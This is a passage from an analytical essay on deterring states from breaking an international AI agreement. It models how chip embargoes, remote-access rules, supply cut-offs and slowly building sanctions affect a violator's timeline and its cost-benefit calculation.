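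Better algorithms can make up for any of these losses. MIRI's draft cites a threefold yearly fall in computing needs, and at that rate a programme could do without a fourfold increase in chips after about 15 months. Yet the MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out a coalition's advantage. Both could be right, because the threefold estimate describes a whole industry with millions of chips for experiments, and a state working alone with far fewer would probably improve its algorithms more slowly. The state's 18-month schedule may also already count on some of this progress.

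### How long American chip rules take to work

Data centre operators can close an account in a day, but governments take much longer to order them to do so. American controls on chip exports to China give some idea of how long, but they don't test deterrence, because China had signed no agreement for them to enforce.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Data centres across Southeast Asia used this gap to rent computing power to companies headquartered in China. The department closed the gap in November 2026, about 37 months later, but maintained that the 2023 rule had always covered rentals.

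Legal doubt caused part of the delay. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised that its rules did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate them. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the new rule. An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by defining remote access before any violation occurs.

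Some rules never take effect. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on AI chips. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

Enforcement against a single company can be slow too. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list a month later, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sales ended at least five months after the investigation began, and possibly well over a year after.

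The department released the rule restricting remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two grace periods. Qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those 90 days are a sixth of the time that a violator with an 18-month programme needs.

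Companies react before the deadlines. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to rent capacity abroad because they expected tighter rules. Within days of the rule's release, however, bankers were reconsidering whether to finance a Singapore cloud company's planned purchase of Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. The rule may therefore reduce the supply of new capacity before it closes any existing account.

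A rule written for an AI agreement would also need a lower threshold. The American rule covers customers who get more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 40 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for any training run.

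### Two programmes with the same deadline

Suppose two states each expect to finish a forbidden programme in month 18. Each needs 12 months of preparation and then a six-month training run on 100,000 chips. One state already has all 100,000. The other has 25,000 and plans to double its stock in month 6 and again in month 12. The sender stops all deliveries on the first day.

The state with 100,000 chips still finishes in month 18. The state with 25,000 needs four times as long for the final run and finishes in month 36, which also gives general sanctions much longer to build up. Other cases fall in between:

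| Chips available for the final run | Length of the run | Programme finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 already in hand | 6 months | Month 18 |
| 60,000 in hand, after losing 40,000 rented abroad | 10 months | Month 22 |
| 25,000 in hand and 25,000 smuggled or made at home by month 12 | 12 months | Month 24 |
| 25,000 in hand | 24 months | Month 36 |

The delays could be longer than this, because a state with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments while it prepares. They could be shorter if its researchers found a way to train the model with less compute.

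They also depend on how fast the sender responds. If the sender takes just over six months to find the programme and cut off deliveries, the first new batch gets through. The violator then has 50,000 chips and finishes in month 24, so the embargo delays the programme by six months instead of 18. If the sender takes more than a year, both batches get through and the embargo causes no delay.

A violator that foresees this will buy chips early, but they may sit idle for a year and lose value, and it would need somewhere to put them. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. A hall for 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 100 megawatts, ten times the threshold above which satellites reliably find data centres. A state that still has to expand is therefore easier both to slow and to catch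 in time.

The terms of the agreement affect which kind of violator the sender will face. If they let states keep adding chips to monitored data centres for permitted uses, a government could expel the inspectors when it already had everything it needed for the final run. Everyone would know at once, but stopping deliveries would no longer help. The sender would need kill switches or some other way to disable chips the violator already had.

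### Gan's figures for slowing a rival

Gan models a different kind of violator, one that makes progress through research instead of a single large training run. He weakens it in three ways and recalculates how long it needs to catch a paused leader:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 1.3 months |
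| Its own research runs a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ideas spread from the leader at half the rate | 14.9 months | 2.9 months |

The two cuts to the follower's research stand for hardware restrictions, and slower diffusion stands for better security around the leader's algorithms.

The gains from hardware restrictions are small partly because a year is too short for slower growth to matter much. If the follower's research capacity would normally double in 12 months, it still rises by 41% at half the growth rate, and its average over the year is only about 17% lower. An embargo on new chips also has no effect at first, because the follower keeps the chips it already has.

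Most of the follower's progress also comes at first from the leader's ideas rather than its own research, and those ideas keep arriving whether or not new chips do. Cutting computing power slows the follower's own research less than proportionally, because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power. To slow that research by a quarter, a sender would have to remove about 44% of the computing power behind it.

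Gan's equations also imply results for more extreme cases, which he doesn't report. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, it would catch up in about 15 months. If its capacity kept growing but the leader's ideas stopped reaching it, it would need about 20 months. With both restrictions, it would need about 39. Each source of progress compensates for the loss of the other, so a sender that blocks both sources causes a far longer delay than the sum of the delays from blocking each alone.

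Even a few months' delay can be useful. In Gan's model, halving diffusion reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 29% to 25% if the leader still pauses for 12 months. It also lets the leader pause for 15.2 months without losing its lead, and this longer pause reduces the chance to 18%. The probabilities are illustrative, like his other inputs.

It is hard to slow the spread of ideas through sanctions, however. A government can stop a shipment after it discovers a violation, but it can't take back what the violator's researchers have already read or stolen, so security has to be in place beforehand. Even a well-guarded model's capabilities can spread through ordinary use, because a rival can train its own system on the model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through its model Claude and passed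 the results off as its own, according to NDTV. If a paused leader keeps selling access to its best model, some diffusion will continue.

Gan's delays are much shorter than the 18 months in the table of training runs because his follower can still make progress without new chips, whereas a state that must complete one enormous run cannot. Nobody knows whether the last stage before decisive capability will require such a run. If it does, a sender would gain much more from denying chips.

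### Factories that stopped in 2025

A trade dispute in 2025 showed how fast a shortage of one input can stop production. On 4 April, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Car makers use these magnets in motors and sensors. In May, Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car on 26 May, just over seven weeks after the restrictions began, reportedly for the same reason.

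The second dispute involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips costing a few cents each. The Dutch government took powers over the company on 30 September. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished most of the chips it made in Europe. Honda halted production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban. China began granting exemptions in early November.

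The two cut-offs did their damage in three to eight weeks, compared with two years for ordinary sanctions. They were faster because each removed something cheap that factories used constantly, kept in small quantities and couldn't quickly buy elsewhere, so neither had to weaken a whole economy.

Every new car uses up a set of magnets, so a car plant with three weeks' supply stops in the fourth week if deliveries end. A data centre can run for years without new chips, because a training run leaves its chips available for the next one. It mainly uses up electricity, which a large state can usually generate itself.

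The comparison is much closer for factories that make AI chips. They need a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate that market. A Chinese chipmaker that depended on imported memory could face a stoppage like Honda's once its stock ran out. The violator's supply of new chips would then fall within weeks or months, but its AI programme would slow only if its progress depended on them. The violator could also stockpile a year's supply of memory before starting, as Honda might have done with Nexperia's chips had it foreseen the shortage.

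### When the violator controls the supplies

China cut off supplies in both disputes. A violator in its position could do the same to a sender, and could do it first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to "tread carefully" because of China's control over rare earths, and that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. A sender that stopped selling chips to China might be unable to build data centres as fast as it had planned.

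Retaliation of this kind has already changed American policy. NDTV reports that Xi used rare earths to push Trump back from three-digit tariffs and to thwart a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. China announced much broader rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025, and the two leaders agreed a truce on 30 October, a very short compliance time by the standards of sanctions research. But tariffs are much easier to give up than enforcement of an AI agreement, and a government that feared superintelligence would presumably tolerate more closed car factories than one bargaining over trade.

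How long each side could hold out would depend heavily on its stocks. Suppose the violator has stockpiled enough chips and parts to keep its programme on schedule for nine months, while the sender's manufacturers have a two-month supply of magnets. If both sides cut off supplies on the same day, the sender would face seven months of stoppages before the violator's programme lost any time. With a ten-month supply, the sender's factories would still be running when the programme began to slow.

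The violator knows when the dispute will begin, so it can stockpile first. But the sender can stockpile more cheaply, because magnets cost little and keep well, while AI chips are expensive and lose much of their value within a few years. New suppliers would also help the sender. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that from January 2027, US procurement rules are due to stop defence contractors from using a range of materials from China, partly to encourage production elsewhere. However, new mines and magnet factories take years to build, so the sender would need its stockpiles until they open.

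Striking first could also alert other states. If a violator suddenly stopped exporting rare earths without a trade dispute to explain it, they would have reason to ask what it was preparing for. The violator might lose months of secrecy, which could be worth more to it than the damage it did. Retaliating only after the sender acts avoids this, but lets the sender choose when the economic conflict starts.

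The United States would be harder to cut off from AI chips than China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and own far more of them than Chinese companies do. A coalition could still stop the supply of new chips if Taiwan stopped making processors, South Korea withheld memory and the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines and servicing. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so the United States could threaten to withdraw it, and that protection is more valuable to them than magnets. If American companies already had enough chips for the final run, even a perfect embargo would come too late to slow that run.

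## The violator's calculation with numbers

Sanctions that don't slow the AI programme can still deter a violator by making the programme too expensive. The fourth premise of the timing argument is that they won't, because the violator expects to gain more from the crossing than it loses beforehand. Violation pays if

$$p\,G > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the programme succeeds, $G$ is how much the leaders value success compared with keeping the agreement, and $C$ is the expected cost of sanctions. $G$ and $C$ are percentages of one year's GDP, so $G = 50\%$ means the leaders would give up half a year's national output to have success rather than keep the agreement.

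The chance $p$ is easy to overstate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help verify agreements, measures the temptation to cheat by how much cheating raises a state's chance of winning the AI race. If a state would have a 30% chance of winning if it cheated and a 10% chance if it didn't, because the agreement might collapse anyway, only the extra 20 points count.

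The rule also leaves out the violator's spending on the programme and the possible loss of the agreement itself, which is what deters the follower in Gan's model. A calculation based on sanctions alone therefore overstates how attractive violation is to a state that values the agreement.

### The cost up to the crossing

Suppose sanctions begin after a response delay of $L$ years, rise evenly over a build-up period of $R$ years to a maximum of $c$ per year, and stop when the violator crosses the threshold at time $T$. Their total cost is

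$$C(T)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } T\le L\\[4pt] \dfrac{c\,(T-L)^2}{2R} & \text{if } L<T\le L+R\\[8pt] c\left(T-L-\dfrac{R}{2}\right) & \text{if } T>L+R\end{cases}$$

The middle line has a squared term because a longer programme faces sanctions for more time and at a higher level. The last line applies the full rate to the time since the sanctions began, less half the build-up period.

This example assumes a response delay of six months, a build-up of two years and a maximum penalty of 5% of GDP. These inputs are illustrative, and so are the results. A violator that reaches decisive capability after one year loses about 0.3% of one year's GDP. One that needs two years loses 2.8%, nine times as much. The loss rises to 7.5% for three years and 17.5% for five. For an economy producing $20 trillion a year, roughly the size of China's, the two-year loss is about $560 billion.

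If the sender responded on the first day of a two-year programme, the cost would rise from 2.8% to 5%. Halving the build-up to one year would have the same effect. Without either change, a chip embargo that stretched the programme to three years would raise the cost to 7.5%.

### Whether 5% is a reasonable maximum

All these totals are proportional to $c$, so a reader who thinks sanctions would cost 10% a year can double them. The 5% used here is higher than the 2.8% loss that Gutmann and colleagues found for the average episode, but most of those sanctions were mild. In *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (2015), Neuenkirch and Neumeier estimate that UN embargoes on nearly all economic activity cut annual growth by more than 5 percentage points. Two years of that would leave output about 10% lower.

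*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) weights each sanctioning country by its share of GDP. For a full unit of exposure on this measure, the estimated loss reaches about 8% of GDP in the third year. Controlling for diplomatic relations lowers the estimate to about 5.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So 5% is within the range of the estimates, but the range is wide.

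Who the violator is may matter more than any average. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, modelled what would happen if each of 3,160 pairs of countries stopped trading. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity by breaking with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less from either break. The United States would fare better than its partner in all 79 of its pairs, and China in all but one.

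Their model holds prices fixed and measures short-run losses, so it may overstate what a country would suffer after a few years of adjustment. Even so, imposing a 5% loss on the United States would probably take a large group of countries, many of which would lose far more than they inflicted. If a coalition could impose only a 1% loss, a two-year programme would cost the state running it less than 0.6% of one year's GDP.

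### When the finishing date is uncertain

No government knows exactly when an unprecedented research programme will finish. A simple model of this uncertainty gives the programme the same chance of finishing in each month that it is still running. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems for anyone to download, makes the same assumption about when an actor obtains a capability.

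If the average time to finish is $\mu$ years, the expected cost is

$$\frac{c\,\mu^2}{R}\;e^{-L/\mu}\left(1-e^{-R/\mu}\right)$$

The expected cost weights the sanctions at each future moment by the chance that the programme is still running. If the programme takes two years on average, the expected cost is 4.9%, compared with 2.8% if it is certain to finish in exactly two years.

The uncertainty raises the expected cost because sanctions cost so much when a programme finishes late. Half of such programmes would finish within 17 months, when sanctions had cost 1% or less. About 8% would still be running after five years, and these account for 46% of the expected cost. A leader who considers only the most likely outcomes will therefore underestimate the expected cost of sanctions.

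*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion using a game between two states. Confidence that superintelligence is feasible encourages them to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure of winning the race, so doubt helps the sender in this model too.

Suppose the violator's leaders believe the mean is two years but it is really ten. They expect sanctions to cost 4.9%, while the true expected cost is about 43%. If they value the expected gain at 15%, they will start a programme that they would have rejected if they had known the true mean.

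Changing a violator's belief in the two-year mean could deter it more than speeding up the sanctions. If full sanctions began on the first day, its expected cost would rise from 4.9% to 10%. If the sender instead persuaded the violator's leaders that there was a one-in-five chance that the ten-year mean was right, the cost would rise to 12.6% with no change to the sanctions. Persuading them may be difficult, since they would have good reason to distrust a rival government that told them their programme was hopeless.

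### When the costs outlast the crossing

The calculations so far use the third premise, that sanctions end at the crossing. If a violator crosses after two years but full sanctions last until year 12, its total cost is 52.5% instead of 2.8%, and nearly all of that comes after the programme has succeeded.

If even a tenth of the sanctions' weight remained from the crossing until year 12, the violator would lose another 5%, nearly twice what it lost before the crossing. Its calculation therefore depends far more on the sanctions ending almost completely than on their building up slowly.

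The economy may also recover slowly, as it did after the episodes that Gutmann and colleagues studied. In the two-year case, output is 3.75% below normal at the crossing. If it stayed at that level for three more years, the total loss would be about 14%, even if the sender lifted every sanction on the day of the crossing. A state with decisive AI capability might recover much faster than an ordinary economy, but its leaders would have to count on that fast recovery too.

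The violator must also account for failure, because only success would give it the power to end the sanctions. Suppose the programme has a 50% chance of success after two years. If it succeeds, the sanctions end and have cost 2.8%. If it fails, they last until year 12 and cost 52.5%. The expected cost is then 27.7%, so success would have to bring a gain of about 55% to justify the attempt. If the sender also lifted the sanctions after a failure, a gain of 5.6% would be enough.

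Senders sometimes lift sanctions soon after a violator gets what it wanted. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations imposed sanctions about six weeks later. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, points out that the sanctions never covered oil, the commodity that mattered most, and that their gradual start gave Mussolini time to consolidate his conquest. The League's members lost the will to continue, even though Italy had nothing like a decisive advantage that could force them to trade with it.

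### The option to stop

A violator could plan to run the programme for three years and, if it hadn't finished by then, abandon it in return for sanctions relief. If the sender agreed and the damage ended at once, sanctions would cost at most 7.5%.

With a mean of two years, this plan has a 78% chance of success and an expected cost of 2.7%. A gain of 3.5% would justify it, whereas a violator committed to carrying on would need a gain of 4.9%. The plan reduces the expected cost even more if the violator's forecast is too optimistic. If the true mean is ten years, the expected cost is about 6% instead of 43%, though the programme has only a 26% chance of finishing in time.

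An offer of relief thus makes starting a violation more attractive, even though the sender needs such an offer to persuade the violator to stop later. Sanctions do no harm for the first six months and little for some time after that, so if relief were certain and immediate, a violator could start for almost any positive gain and quit once the sanctions became too painful.

In practice, relief is uncertain and takes time. Iacoviello stresses that a target has no reason to comply if it expects the sanctions to continue regardless, and he notes that many recent measures, including restrictions on China's access to chipmaking technology, appear indefinite. A sender would be especially reluctant to offer relief if it couldn't confirm that the target had deleted a model.

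Slow recovery also discourages stopping. Suppose success is worth 15% to the leaders described earlier, who put an 80% chance on a two-year mean and 20% on a ten-year mean. Each month without success makes the ten-year mean look more likely, and after three years they would put its chance at 45%.

If stopping ended the damage at once, the violator would quit after about two years and seven months. By then it would expect about a one-in-three chance of success per year, so another year's work would be worth about 5% of a year's output, the same as the loss from a year of sanctions. But suppose output stayed 5% below normal for three years after the violator gave up, while success would end the damage immediately. By quitting, the violator would then lose 15% of a year's output as well as its chance at the prize, so it would do better to continue until about year seven and a half. Damage that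 persists after sanctions end increases the losses from a violation, but it can also give a violator that has already started a reason to continue.

### How a crossing date changes the 1995 result

In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's 1995 model, the target adapts to sanctions while learning that they are real. It eventually complies if the damage it cannot avoid by adapting exceeds what it gains from its misconduct. By that rule, a 5% loss each year should in the end make the target give up a policy that brings in 3% each year.

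In the model's main example, the unavoidable damage is 1.5 units per period. The target complies after five periods if misconduct yields 1 unit per period, after 21 if it yields 1.2, and after 91 if it yields 1.4. At 1.6 it never complies. Compliance takes longer as the yield approaches the damage because the target must be more certain that sanctions will continue before it gives in. A violator with a yield of 1.2 that expected to cross the threshold after ten periods would therefore expect to finish well before it would have complied.

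The crossing date also changes what the violator compares. The 1995 rule compares yearly damage with yearly yield, on the assumption that both could go on forever. If sanctions end at the crossing, the violator compares totals instead. Suppose a forbidden programme yields 3% of GDP a year from the start, perhaps through its commercial by-products, not counting the value of the crossing. Over two years it yields 6%, while sanctions cost 2.8%, so violation pays even though full sanctions would cost more than 3% a year. Sanctions cost more in total only if the crossing takes longer than three years and nine months.

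If the violator gets the whole prize only when it reaches decisive capability, it needs to weigh that prize against only the remaining cost. A violator certain of finishing in year three faces a cost of 7.5% at the start, but only 2.5% with six months left. Its reason to continue gets stronger as the date approaches, while the target in the 1995 model can become more willing to comply.

Something close to the 1995 rule applies again when the date is uncertain and the violator can stop freely. A prize worth 8% of GDP, with a mean wait of two years, has an expected yield of about 4% of GDP a year. The violator should continue until sanctions cost more than that, which happens after about two years and one month. If the prize is worth more than 10% of GDP, the expected yield exceeds the sanctions' maximum cost of 5%, and the violator never stops. Keeping the same sanctions in place for longer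 won't change this unless its leaders lose confidence in their forecast.

### Leaders in a hurry

Caring less about the future can make a leader either more or less responsive to sanctions. In the 1995 model, impatience makes the target comply sooner, because the damage is greatest at the start and an impatient target gives early damage more weight. A target that values the next period at 60% of the present one gives in after one period, while one that values it at 99% holds out for seven. Gan notes an effect in the other direction, in which discounting makes a late finding matter less to the violator, so deterrence requires more monitoring.

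In the timing argument, the effect of discounting depends on whether the sanctions end at the crossing. If they do, the costs come before the gain, so impatience makes violation slightly less attractive. A leader who discounts at 20% a year, compounded continuously, needs a gain of 3.1% at the crossing to justify a two-year programme, compared with 2.8% without discounting. If full sanctions last until year 12, most of the costs come after the gain, and the same discounting cuts the necessary gain from 52.5% to 24.4%. Impatience therefore weakens the threat of long sanctions, which would otherwise do the most to compensate for a slow start.

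A leader who expects to lose office soon may reason in much the same way, since a successor will have to govern under the later sanctions. But sanctions can also increase the risk of losing office, and van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk observe that this risk may make a despot far more concerned with the present.

Suppose full sanctions add 10 percentage points to a leader's annual risk of being overthrown, and lighter sanctions add proportionally less. The extra chance of losing power would be about 5% over a two-year programme and 30% over a five-year one. Many leaders would care more about that than about losing a few points of GDP. The research Iacoviello reviews is divided on how much autocrats have to fear: they can shift costs onto their subjects, but poor economic results may threaten them more because they lack democratic legitimacy.

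### When the stakes matter more than the timing

The table shows the gain needed to make violation worthwhile in each of these cases. It assumes that the programme ends on the same date, and that the violator then gets the same relief, whether the programme succeeds or fails.

| Case | Gain needed if success is certain (% of one year's GDP) | Gain needed with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
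| Crossing after one year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Crossing after two years | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Crossing after five years | 17.5 | 35 |
| Uncertain date, mean of two years | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Uncertain date, mean of ten years | 43 | 86 |
| Crossing after two years, sanctions until year 12 | 52.5 | 105 |
| Same case, future discounted at 20% a year | 24.4 | 49 |

None of these amounts is large compared with the value people usually attach to a decisive advantage over every other state. The largest is about a year's GDP. For a leader who thinks the winner will dominate the world indefinitely, the fourth premise is easy to satisfy in every row, even those where sanctions last a decade.

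It is then doubtful that the violator goes ahead because sanctions are slow. One way to check is to ask what the leaders would do if the sender could impose full sanctions on the first day:

| Time to crossing | Cost of slow sanctions (% of one year's GDP) | Cost of full sanctions from day one |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.3 | 5 |
| Two years | 2.8 | 10 |
| Three years | 7.5 | 15 |
| Five years | 17.5 | 25 |

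The speed of sanctions changes a state's decision only if its expected gain lies between the cost of slow sanctions and the cost of immediate ones. For a two-year programme, slow sanctions are enough to deter a state that expects to gain less than 2.8%, and even immediate sanctions fail to deter one that expects to gain more than 10%. Speed matters most for short programmes, where immediate sanctions cost the state many times as much as slow ones. For a five-year programme, they cost it only 43% more.

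The delay saves the violator at most $c\,(L+R/2)$, which is 7.5% of one year's GDP on these figures, however long the programme lasts. A sender that acted instantly, without making the sanctions harsher or keeping them on for longer, could therefore add no more than this to the violator's cost.

Suppose leaders give a two-year programme a one-in-five chance of success. If they value success at between 14% and 50% of a year's GDP, or $2.8 trillion to $10 trillion in a $20 trillion economy, the timing of sanctions determines whether sanctions deter them. A leader who thinks of advanced AI mainly as a huge industry could well value success in that range, so faster sanctions might deter them.

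For a leader who values success at ten years of GDP, the same one-in-five chance gives an expected gain of 200% of one year's GDP. Immediate sanctions at the 5% rate would cost 10% over two years. An embargo as severe as the one on Iraq, which cost roughly half of national product a year, would cost 100% over the same period even if it took full effect on the first day, which is still only half the expected gain. Iacoviello names several prominent failures of sanctions, including those against North Korea's nuclear programme, and suggests that sanctions face fundamental limits when a government thinks its core interests or survival are at stake. Changing the timing of the sanctions would not have removed that problem.

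A lower estimate of the prize, or of the chance of winning it, could change such a leader's mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For a violator that is otherwise certain to win, that risk removes the whole expected gain if its leaders consider catastrophe about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If they consider it only twice as bad, more than half of the gain remains, and a prize worth ten years of GDP would still outweigh even the embargo on Iraq.
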